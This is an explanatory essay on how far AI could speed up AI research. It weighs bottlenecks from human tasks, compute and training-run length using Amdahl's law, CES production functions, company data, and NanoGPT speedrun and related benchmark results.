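People who expect Amdahl's law to limit AI research may be thinking of any of three obstacles in this project. The ten days of design and interpretation are *human work*. If an AI did that work instantly, the project would take ten days and be twice as fast. The experiments take ten days because of *scarce compute*. With twice as many chips they would take five days, and with ten times as many they would all run at once and finish in one. More chips than that would not shorten the remaining day, which is *waiting time*.

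An AI might also get around the shortage of chips by running fewer experiments. If it could tell in advance that only 20 of the 100 experiments were worth running, those 20 would take two days. If design and interpretation were also instant, the project would be ten times as fast as it was originally. Much of the argument about compute is over how often researchers, human or AI, can avoid computation by thinking harder.

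### Can a few slow human tasks hold back the rest?

Some of the highest published speedups come from AI 2027, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues. It expresses AI's contribution as a *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. The multiplier rises at four milestones. For each gap between them, the forecast also estimates how long people would need without AI help. These are the median estimates:

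| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5× | 3.4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25× | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250× | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000× | – |

Without AI, people would need about 117 years to get from the first milestone to the last. If each multiplier stays constant until the next milestone, the same work takes about 1.8 years. It takes less time if the multiplier rises between milestones.

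Steve Newman wrote *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* because he doubted these multipliers. He argues that speedups this large require AI to accelerate nearly every detail of the work, including cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety. In his example described earlier, ten of 200 activities stay slow, and because they make up 1% of the work, they limit the overall speedup to 100 times.

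A limit of 100 would rule out the two highest multipliers in the table, but replacing 250 with 100 only raises the total from 1.8 years to 2.4. A limit of 10 would raise it to about 12 years. Newman's objection therefore changes the forecast much more if the slow activities make up a tenth of the work than if they make up a hundredth.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the way the milestones are defined rules out ten slow activities. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher can do the job of the best human researcher about 30 times as fast, including any tasks that would otherwise be bottlenecks. The limit of 3,000 mentioned earlier is based on that speed.

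Greenblatt compares AI research with pure mathematics, which he assumes for simplicity needs no compute. If there were a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times as fast, he expects mathematics would advance more than 1,000 times faster, even though it also involves many different activities. AI research might not speed up as much because its ideas need testing on chips, so he thinks the objection has to be about compute.

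Newman answered that speed and numbers do not always make up for poor quality. If AIs choose experiments badly, a huge number of fast AIs may still choose badly, and people will have to keep making the choices. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes a similar point about standard economic models of research, which add up researchers as if they differed only in how much they produce. Tadepalli calls one implication of these models implausible, namely that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

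Greenblatt replied that an AI with this weakness would not yet count as a superhuman AI researcher, and that Newman's real disagreement was therefore with the forecast's 3.4-year timeline for reaching that milestone. Newman accepted this. He later withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit research after each milestone, but he suspected that the milestones would take longer to reach because each covered more skills than he had realised. He still doubted that research could go hundreds of times faster with roughly fixed supplies of compute, data and human experts.

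Newman and Lifland largely agree that slow human tasks are a bottleneck only until AI can do all of them. They are less sure how long that will take. Newman expects AI to lag on messy tasks whose results are hard to check. Lifland thinks the lag will be shorter, because even a coding project that takes people months offers few easy checks along the way. An AI that learns to handle such projects may therefore be close to handling messier research.

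### What happens when people move to the slow tasks

Newman's limit of 100 assumes that everyone keeps doing the same job. In practice, people whose work AI has taken over could help with the ten slow activities. Tadepalli derives a limit for this case. Let *a* be the share of research tasks that AI can do. Let *σ* be the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, which here applies to the different research tasks. If AI does its share in unlimited quantities and the staff divide themselves among the rest, research can speed up by at most

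(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

When σ is ½, this simplifies to 1/(1 − a)², the square of Amdahl's limit. If AI takes over 99% of the tasks, removing that work makes research 100 times faster. Each remaining task can then have 100 times as many people on it, which makes research another 100 times faster, or 10,000 times in total. With half the tasks automated, the limit is 4 times instead of Amdahl's 2.

The higher limit is only realistic if 100 people can finish a task 100 times as fast as one person, and if newcomers are as good at the task as the people already doing it. The second condition is doubtful if the last tasks require rare judgement. The square is therefore best read as the most that moving people around could achieve.

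### Where people slow down research at Anthropic

Anthropic's published figures on its own staff show how far human work limits research today. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

In March 2026 Anthropic also asked 130 people from its research teams how much more they produced with its model Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since some people may not have thought carefully about the question and software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

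Both numbers can be roughly right, because writing code is only part of an engineer's job. Suppose an engineer used to spend 80% of her time writing code and 20% reviewing other people's. If she now writes 8 times as fast but reviews at the same speed, the same work takes 30% of the original time, so she is 3.3 times as productive. Reviewing now takes up two thirds of her time. The starting shares are invented, but the example shows how human review could become the bottleneck that Anthropic reports.

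Anthropic responded by automating part of the review, so Claude now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they enter the codebase. When the company ran this check on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website claude.ai. Human reviewers would still have had to find the rest, but the example shows that a slow task can become a target for automation soon after it becomes the bottleneck.

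Choosing what to work on may be harder to automate. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. To test Claude's judgement, it collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked several models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of November 2025's best model in 51% of cases and those of April 2026's best model in 64%.

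Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so this result does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Claude did better when people had already set the goal. In one project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

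In its July 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model was "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers and did not cross its threshold for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of progress.

A fourfold gain in what each researcher produces is compatible with that conclusion. Suppose human work takes up half of research time and the rest is spent on experiments that AI does not shorten. Making the human half 4 times as fast would then make research only 1.6 times as fast overall. Anthropic has not published the actual split, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a survey of individual output cannot be used as a progress multiplier. In late 2024, Lifland cited a survey that asked about the multiplier directly, and the median answer was 1.15, from only four researchers.

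### Waiting that faster thinking does not shorten

Greenblatt's argument about mathematicians applies to work that consists of thinking. It does not apply to the time a training run takes, so the limits from earlier sections still hold.

Some of the waiting is for physical work. A commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that large runs need technicians to connect the network, test the hardware and replace parts that fail while the model trains. A superhuman AI researcher without a body would still have to wait for people to do this. The commenter claims that such problems stretched the training of GPT-4.5 from a planned month or two to over a year. Epoch AI's estimate is much shorter, at 90 to 165 days, though the commenter's figure may include preparation and failed attempts.

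Scarce compute causes some of the waiting time when a company could run the same job on more chips. In the earlier example of a company with 100,000 chips, a run that takes three months on 40,000 of them would take 36.5 days on all 100,000. The company waits almost two months longer because it needs the other chips for something else. Extra chips shorten the run only while the calculation spreads efficiently across them.

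Another commenter suggests that a fast-thinking AI could avoid slow methods altogether. Evolution takes millions of years to produce a better flying animal, but people used faster methods and built aeroplanes far heavier than any bird. An AI might similarly limit itself to ideas it can test quickly on very small models, then apply what it learned in one or two large runs. Newman replies that finding better algorithms is only one part of building a leading model, and that tests on small models might improve some abilities and miss others.

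### Chips for running AI researchers

A company might have enough compute for one use and too little for another, at least until it moves chips between them. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between chips that run experiments, chips that run the AI researchers and chips that train new models. They treat data as another possible bottleneck.

AI systems that do research need chips even when they aren't running experiments. Tadepalli measures the supply of these chips by how many human researchers' work the AI systems running on them can do. If a company employs 1,000 researchers and can run AI systems that do the work of another 9,000, its research capacity can be at most 10 times what it was, even if AI can do every task. Teaching AI to do more tasks would spread the same chips over more work. To go further without buying chips, the company would have to get the same work from its AI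 systems with less compute.

In Tadepalli's model, a software intelligence explosion therefore requires AI to learn the remaining human tasks fast enough and the cost of running it to fall fast enough. The return on research effort must exceed 1 in both areas, because otherwise each round of progress requires more research effort than the previous round made possible. Using recent data, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for learning new tasks, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, but only 1.07 for reducing running costs, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

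In 80% of the simulations, efficiency was the tighter constraint, so on these numbers the cost of running AI researchers is more likely to hold back progress than the tasks that only people can do. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations. The model leaves out the compute needed to run experiments and train new AI models, so the 49% figure doesn't account for whether either would slow progress.

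### Amdahl's law as a production function

To study the compute needed for experiments, economists use a production function, a formula for how much output a given combination of inputs produces. Let *L* be the amount of research labour, from people and AI together, and *K* the amount of compute. Set both to 1 today, along with *Y*, the pace of research. One common function is

Y = ((1 − p)K^r + pL^r)^(1/r)

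The exponent *r* determines how easily labour can replace compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r), is the same for any mix of the two inputs, so economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function.

Keep compute fixed at 1, multiply labour by s, and set r to −1. The formula becomes

Y = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

When r is −1, the total time is the time the labour stage takes plus the time the compute stage takes, which is Amdahl's law. The law is therefore one member of a larger family, with an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of ½. Other values of r describe research in which labour can replace compute more easily or less easily.

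Whenever r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero as labour grows, which leaves a limit of

(1 − p)^(1/r)

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, calculates this limit with p at 0.5. The table adds the speedups along the way:

| Exponent r | Elasticity σ | 10× labour | 100× labour | 1,000× labour | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
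| −1 (Amdahl's law) | 0.50 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 3.9× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 10× | 32× |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | None |

At r = 0 the formula becomes K^(1−p) × L^p, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. Each tenfold increase in labour then multiplies the pace by the same factor, with no upper limit. The pace also has no limit when r is above 0. When r is far below −1, extra labour achieves almost nothing unless compute grows with it. Amdahl's law is therefore a pessimistic assumption about compute, but not the most pessimistic one.

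The value of p matters as much as r. In this formula, 1% more labour would raise the pace by p% today. If p were 0.75 instead of 0.5, the limit on the speed-up at r = −0.4 would be 32 times instead of 5.7. The gain from extra labour shrinks as AI adds more of it. With p starting at 0.5 and r at −0.4, after labour has grown 100-fold, another 1% raises the pace by only about 0.14%.

Greenblatt uses a thought experiment to argue that the limit is probably not close. He considers an AI company with as many chips as OpenAI but only 300 researchers, all of ordinary ability, who think and write code 100 times more slowly. Most people would expect it to make far less progress. If having fewer, slower researchers would slow progress so much, he argues, having more, faster ones should speed it up a great deal, unless today's balance between labour and compute is special for some reason.

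Amdahl's law allows the lopsided result that he finds suspicious. With p at 0.5 and r at −1, cutting labour to a hundredth makes research about 50 times slower, but multiplying it by 100 makes research only twice as fast. The thought experiment therefore can't settle the question by itself, though the sceptic still has to explain why extra labour stops helping near the amount that companies happen to have now.

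### What four companies' spending reveals

Researchers at Epoch AI argued that compute would stop a software intelligence explosion early, using a 2014 estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American factories. They chose this estimate as an example because they knew of no good one for AI research. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to r of about −0.4 and, with p at 0.5, a maximum speedup of roughly 6 times.

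Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to produce one. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year and includes its number of employees, average pay, research compute and the price of that compute.

Their method uses the way companies respond to prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to pay, a company that can easily replace staff with compute will buy much more compute per employee. One that needs the two in fixed proportions will not. This gives an equation that they could fit to the data:

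ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(pay ÷ price of compute)

The price of compute fell far during the decade, and companies bought so much more of it that Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58. That corresponds to an r of about 0.6, so research labour could replace compute easily enough that speed would have no limit.

They then tried assuming that a research team needs experiments close in size to the largest training runs, which have grown enormously. In this version, the input alongside labour is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, which depends on the ratio of its research compute to its training compute. The price of one such experiment rose faster than pay, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they needed the experiments and could not use more staff instead.

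On this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments. Data from the same companies and years therefore give estimates near opposite ends of the CES family, depending on whether the essential input is taken to be calculations or large experiments.

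When Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in the data, the second estimate has a standard error of 0.42. Its 95% interval then reaches up to about 0.7, which includes the less extreme values of Amdahl's ½ and the manufacturing figure. The first estimate has a larger standard error, 0.66, but its interval stays above 1.

Each version has a serious weakness. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate moved from 2.58 to −0.10. The experiment version lacks data, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years. They assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that this version's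 estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

There are signs that it has, since final runs took a much smaller share of the compute for Olmo 3 than for earlier Olmo models. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and the study assumes that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025. Because the study covers only four companies and relies on so much guesswork, its results are better evidence that the choice of input matters than that either elasticity estimate is right.

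### Can better experiments make up for missing chips?

Forethought gives several reasons to expect compute to be less of a bottleneck in AI research than in a factory. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten, and nobody has tested the formula at such extreme ratios. The estimates also measure what happens when a business hires more workers, not when its workers become more intelligent or think faster.

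Davidson argues that the extra intelligence could make experiments better. Researchers can design each one to answer a more useful question, run it on a smaller model, and stop it early when the result is clear. He cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers what would happen if every researcher at a company became as good as its best one. Their median guess was that progress would go 6 times faster. He thinks a maximum speedup of less than 10 times from unlimited AI labour is implausible, which for p = 0.5 rules out any r below about −0.3.

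Greenblatt is more optimistic about the value of choosing projects well. He guesses that the best employee at an AI company gets about 10 times as much out of the same compute as the median one. If an AI were ahead of the best employee by twice the gap between the best and the median, it would get 100 times as much out of that compute as the best employee does. He calls this a naive extrapolation, and it depends on large gains remaining beyond what the best human researchers achieve. Neither his figure nor the survey comes from an experiment that held compute fixed and varied who chose the projects.

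AI can also reduce the compute that each experiment needs. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. The effect has been small in at least one well-known case. Whitfill and Wu note that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the training time of Google's language models by 1%. But if gains like this accumulate, the supply of experiments grows along with the supply of AI researchers, and the sceptic can no longer treat it as fixed.

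The mathematics shows how much depends on this. Whitfill and Wu describe the rate at which algorithms improve as

rate = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a constant, and F is the CES function of compute and labour. The exponent φ reflects how past progress affects the difficulty of finding more, and λ reflects how much effort is wasted when many researchers work at once. Suppose AI does the research, so that L grows in proportion to A, while K stays fixed. If σ is below 1, F eventually levels off. Explosive growth then requires φ to be above 1, which would mean human researchers alone could cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible. If σ is above 1, explosive growth only requires φ + λ to be above 1.

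Suppose better algorithms multiply the number of experiments as well as the number of AI researchers. Doubling both inputs of a CES function doubles its output, so F grows in proportion to A whatever the elasticity. The rate then depends on A^(φ+λ), and the easier condition applies even if labour and experiments cannot replace each other at all.

Better algorithms ease the bottleneck only if experiments on models of a given ability stay useful. If the experimental models have to keep up with the largest ones, better algorithms do not allow more experiments, because a company will use the same improvements to make its largest models more capable. Some ideas need large tests. A method for teaching models to reason through hard problems may show no benefit on a model too weak to solve any of them, and a change that helps a small model can harm a large one.

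Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson says it did not. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the claim, in which only near-frontier experiments produce algorithmic progress. It is weaker evidence about how far small experiments could replace large ones, because companies kept running some large ones throughout the decade.

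Davidson concludes that r is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would have little effect on the early stages of an explosion. The table suggests more caution, because the effect of 1,000 times as much labour varies threefold across that range, from research going 10 times faster at r = −0.2 to 32 times faster at r = 0. He puts the chance of an explosion despite the shortage of compute at 10–40%, where an explosion means at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware.

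## How much can the fast loops deliver before they run out?

The nested-loop formula assumes that fast-loop gains on a single model run out, but it uses invented numbers for their size and how soon they end. Measuring these requires a problem that people have worked on for a long time, with a record of every improvement. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

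### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters on eight H100 chips until its prediction error on a fixed sample of text falls to a set target. They can change the architecture, the training algorithm and the code, but not the chips or the target. Training took about 45 minutes in May 2024. By April 2026, 82 records had together made it 33 times faster, bringing it under two minutes. Because a trial takes only minutes, the contest is almost a pure fast loop.

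METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated how much human work these improvements took. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which took about 140 hours and improved training time by 9.8% in total. The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, then raised those estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. The two methods gave 14 to 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This figure is very uncertain, partly because it leaves out earlier research that contributors borrowed.

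The easy gains came first. METR estimates that people did about $50,000 worth of work up to around record 19 and $200,000 worth afterwards. The later work cut training time by 57%, a 2.3-times speedup, so the early work must account for a speedup of about 14 times. Early contributors mostly imported techniques that other researchers had already developed.

Human progress then continued but took more effort. Each further 1% improvement took about the same effort as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, but it found no sign that human progress had plateaued.

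### What six AI models added

METR then gave six AI models the code from record 78, which trained the model in about 86 seconds. Each AI worked alone for up to five days, with 32 chips and up to $10,000 for its own running costs and experiments.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR re-ran their final code. The models had treated random variation as improvement. GPT-5.5 found a real gain of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 found about 1.5%, the size of one or two typical human contributions.

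METR summarises each result as an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people would have achieved the same improvement as the AI. The AI is the better buy only below that budget. The horizon was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. Both figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1% improvement, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120.

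The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the two models' ideas good enough to accept, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions, most of which varied the same few settings. It also found a faster way to load the training data, which the maintainer liked best.

These results probably understate what the same models could do elsewhere. Record 78 already included improvements found by AI, and people had been optimising the code for almost two years. METR chose a late starting point because, in trial runs from record 12, models drew on later records from their training data.

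The gains from the newer models also kept growing roughly with the logarithm of spending, into the thousands of dollars. This resembles the case in which each doubling of effort adds about the same amount and the total has no ceiling. But a budget of $10,000 is too small to show whether the gains would eventually stop.

### Why the starting code matters

A gain of 1.5% is much smaller than the 52-fold speedup that Claude Mythos Preview achieved in Anthropic's test on training code, described earlier. Most of the difference probably comes from the starting code, even if Mythos Preview is much better at this work.

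Human performance on the two tasks suggests the same. A skilled person can make that code 4 times faster in four to eight hours, but the same amount of work would improve the speedrun by only 0.25% to 0.5%.

Anthropic says the size of the speedup matters less than comparisons on the same code. In less than a year, its models went from a 3-times speedup, slightly worse than a person could achieve in a day, to a 52-times speedup, which is far better. But speeding up a real training run would require improving code that Anthropic's engineers have already optimised, and the test does not show how much the models could improve such code.

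### Picking the low apples

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers an explanation that fits both results. It compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. In the model, people can eventually reach all the apples, while an AI agent picks faster but can only reach those below a certain height.

Let *λ* be the share of apples within the agent's reach. Let *x_H* and *x_A* be the money spent on people and on agents, and *r_H* and *r_A* the rates at which that money finds apples. Then

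share of apples left = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

The part that starts with λ covers the low apples, which people and agents both pick. The rest covers the high apples, which only people pick, so spending more on agents cannot reduce it.

For example, suppose half the apples hang low. Every $1,000 spent on people finds about 1% of the apples still on the tree, and money spent on agents finds low apples ten times as fast. These numbers are illustrative:

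| Budget | Apples left, people only | Apples left, agents only | Apples left, agents first, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 90% | 68% | 68% |
| $50,000 | 61% | 50% | 42% |
| $100,000 | 37% | 50% | 25% |
| $200,000 | 14% | 50% | 9% |

Agents do better than people until the budget reaches about $69,000, which is their expenditure horizon in this example. The best plan is to spend the first $22,000 on agents and everything after that on people. Agents would find only a ninth as many apples with a second $22,000 as with the first.

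With this plan, the agents give the company a fixed head start worth about $37,000. However large its budget, the company ends up where a rival without AI would be after spending that much more. After the switch, each dollar brings the same percentage improvement as it would without AI, so the agents do not permanently speed up progress.

Cunningham and Shetty estimate that this jump, for agents of March 2026, is equivalent to between a week and a month of professional work, based on what they call a loose reading of the evidence. The 1.5% gain that Opus 4.8 found on the speedrun is equivalent to about 24 hours of human work, or three working days.

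The model leaves out agents that help people work faster and treats the search for apples as random. It also assumes that picking one apple never makes another easier to reach, although Cunningham and Shetty note that human discoveries create new openings for agents.

How soon agents run out of work depends on how hard the useful ideas are to find. In an April note, METR (2026) classified the first 77 speedrun records, which together made training 31 times faster, by how obvious the ideas were. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as switching to a faster software library, made training about 21 times faster. If the factors multiply, deeper ideas contributed only the remaining factor of about 1.5.

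By this measure, most of the gain came from the kind of idea agents can already find. Four of the 77 records are credited to an AI system alongside a person, and METR judged all four ideas shallow or moderate. *Aster (2026)*, which describes one of the systems, reports three of the gains as 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%.

But deep ideas can matter beyond the contest. One of them, Muon, is a new method for adjusting a model's parameters that cut training time by 21%. Developers have since used it to train very large models such as Kimi K2.

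### Does a better model keep finding gains for longer?

In the apple-picking model, a more capable agent can reach higher. It starts on a tree that earlier agents have already picked, so what it adds depends on how many apples hang between their reach and its own. In the simpler nested-loop formula, the fast loops add the same amount to every new model.

METR tested only older models. Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 came out too late to be included, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The AI company Prime Intellect tested all three on another version of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of time and lets contestants change only the learning algorithm and a few related settings.

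The agents in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* started from code that needed 3,290 training steps, while the human record was 2,600. Opus 4.8 closed 39% of that gap in three days, and Opus 5 closed 54% in about the same time. Fable 5 closed 41% on the first day and kept improving, but it took 8.7 days to double that to 82%. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs. The best results combined techniques similar to those in published research.

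*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, separates how quickly a model makes progress from how far it gets. In the test, 20 models and 24 human experts worked on the same kinds of research problem, with up to 40 hours on one chip per run. The model or expert chose the experiments, and a separate AI wrote the code.

On these tasks, the speed at which AI finds improvements is growing much faster than the total improvement it can find. The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and since December 2025 the best models' advantage on this measure has doubled about every three months. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

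Newer models keep improving their results for longer. In 43% of Fable 5.1's 40-hour runs, the model was still improving its result after 30 hours, compared with 21% for GPT-5. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Forty hours may be too short to expect one.

The tasks also gave quick, reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks.

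Some plateaus come more from how an agent works than from a shortage of ideas. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting (2026)* finds that agents become more cautious as they accumulate past attempts, and stall long before their budget runs out. Giving the best result so far to a new agent with no memory of those attempts helps. Combining this with a team of agents that share ideas improved results by an average of 10% over other teams working in parallel.

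Agents also waste effort on false leads. In the speedrun records that *Open-Endedness Bench (2026)* examined, later experiments built on 91% of the results that agents took for improvements, but only 16% of those results beat the best so far. More computing power may not solve this. *RSI Arena (2026)* gave ten agents up to 1,000 chip-hours each to train a model and found almost no correlation between the hours they used and their progress on benchmarks. Because this compares different agents, it does not show how extra hours would affect any one of them.

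Better software around the model could remove some of these problems without a new training run. A plateau in today's tests therefore shows only that a particular agent has stopped finding gains, which is not enough to establish the ceiling F in the formula.

### Growth spurts

Fast-loop progress can also stall because AI improves only some parts of the software. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Suppose building a model requires two kinds of computation, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂. The amount of compute each needs is 1 divided by its efficiency. The two amounts add up, so overall efficiency A is given by

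1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If AI improves only A₂, the compute for that part shrinks towards zero and A approaches A₁. This is Amdahl's law applied to compute instead of time.

If each part uses half the compute at first, improving only the second part can at most double A, just as speeding up half of a process can at most double its overall speed. At the start, a 1% improvement in A₂ raises A by 0.5%. Once the second part is 10 times more efficient, the same improvement raises A by only 0.09%.

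Google's AlphaEvolve agent, for example, cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Cunningham and Shetty report that it made an important piece of the training code 23% faster, so that piece must have taken up about 5% of the training time. Even making it instantaneous would have saved only about 5%.

A part can also have its own limit on improvement. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as the efficiency of running a finished model, and less with new architectures, which take many resources to test. Rapid growth lasts longer if AI starts to improve the slower part before the gains from the faster one run out.

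This limit doesn't depend on how long a training run takes. Even with instant training runs, a company's progress would stall if AI kept improving only A₂.

### Improving a model without retraining it

A 2023 study by Tom Davidson and colleagues, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure fast-loop gains on finished models. It covered techniques such as better prompts, tools and ways of choosing among several answers. For each, the researchers estimated how much extra training compute would have improved a benchmark score by the same amount. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. The gains applied to particular tasks, so multiplying them together would overstate the total.

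AI developers have since built tool use and step-by-step reasoning into the training of their models, which leaves less for outside software to add. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a scaffold that made Claude Opus 5 think for longer between experiments. It used compute 1.38 times as efficiently, but the 95% interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The whole process also cost 53% more. In Prime Intellect's tests, changing the software around Kimi K3 moved its best result only from 2,974 steps to 2,930.

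These comparisons involve only one or two scaffolds, so they are weak evidence about how good the best possible one could be. They also measure results, which leaves out fast-loop gains that only reduce costs. For example, Jaffe and Sherburn made a small change to how their scaffold reused earlier text, which cut the cost of running the model that designed the experiments about fivefold without affecting its performance. For a company running thousands of AI researchers on a fixed number of chips, a saving like that could matter more than a slightly better score.

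### Front-loaded gains

Gains that eventually run out can still come in a burst soon after AI takes over research, before any limit on the long-run rate of progress takes effect. With these *front-loaded gains*, progress could be much faster at first, even if training runs hold it to 4 times its normal speed in the long run.

Suppose a company's automated researchers immediately find improvements worth one year of normal progress, after which progress continues at 4 times its normal speed. In the first three months, this faster pace adds another year of progress, so the company has made two years of progress in total, an average of 8 times the normal speed. Over two years, it makes nine years of progress, and the average falls to 4.5 times.

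More generally, if the burst is worth *G* years of normal progress and the long-run speedup is *c*, the average speedup over the first *t* years is

average speedup = c + G/t

With G equal to 1 and c equal to 4, this gives:

| Time since automation | Years of normal progress made | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 8× |
| 6 months | 3 | 6× |
| 1 year | 5 | 5× |
| 2 years | 9 | 4.5× |
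| 10 years | 41 | 4.1× |

Even if the burst were spread over the first three months, the average for those months would still be 8 times. This assumes the company can use the improvements straight away. If half of them were training methods that had to wait three months for the next large model, the average for the first three months would fall to 6 times, though the two-year average would stay the same.

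It is harder to say whether a burst worth a full year of progress is realistic. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining triples each year. At that rate, Opus 4.8's 1.5% improvement to the speedrun equals about five days of progress, and the 11% improvement Karpathy's agent found in less heavily optimised code equals about five weeks. Anthropic's 52-fold speedup would equal 3.6 years if it applied to real training runs, but Anthropic says it does not.

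A burst worth a year would therefore require far larger gains than agents have found in well-optimised code. It is most plausible if much of a company's software has received less attention than its main training code, or if a new model can find many improvements that earlier models could not. But companies already use agents and release new models often. If they make the improvements as each model allows, they may see a series of small bursts instead of one large one.

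The size of G depends on how many improvements AI can find and how much compute it needs to test them, not on how long a training run takes. The length of a training run limits c, the long-run speedup. Since G/t can be very large when t is small, a limit of 4 times on the long-run speedup doesn't limit how fast progress could be in the first few months.

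## Can training runs be made shorter or rarer?

After the early burst, the speedup depends on how much time a company spends waiting for training runs. It can wait less by using better algorithms to finish each run sooner, or by saving up improvements and training new models less often. But a shorter run produces a weaker model than a longer one would, and training less often leaves the company working with old models for longer.

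### Turning better algorithms into shorter runs

Suppose algorithmic efficiency has grown 64-fold since a company's last 100-day run. On the same chips, another 100-day run would have 64 times the effective compute of the last one, a 50-day run 32 times, and a 25-day run 16 times. The company could match the old model in about a day and a half. Each doubling of efficiency can therefore double the next model's effective compute or halve its training time, but not both.

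Tom Davidson uses this trade-off in Forethought's note on retraining. His median estimate is that, once AI does all the research, algorithmic efficiency must double about five times before research goes twice as fast, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, the training run must also take half as long. This requires a sixth doubling, which is used to shorten the run rather than improve the model. Davidson assumes that the smaller training computation can still use all the chips efficiently.

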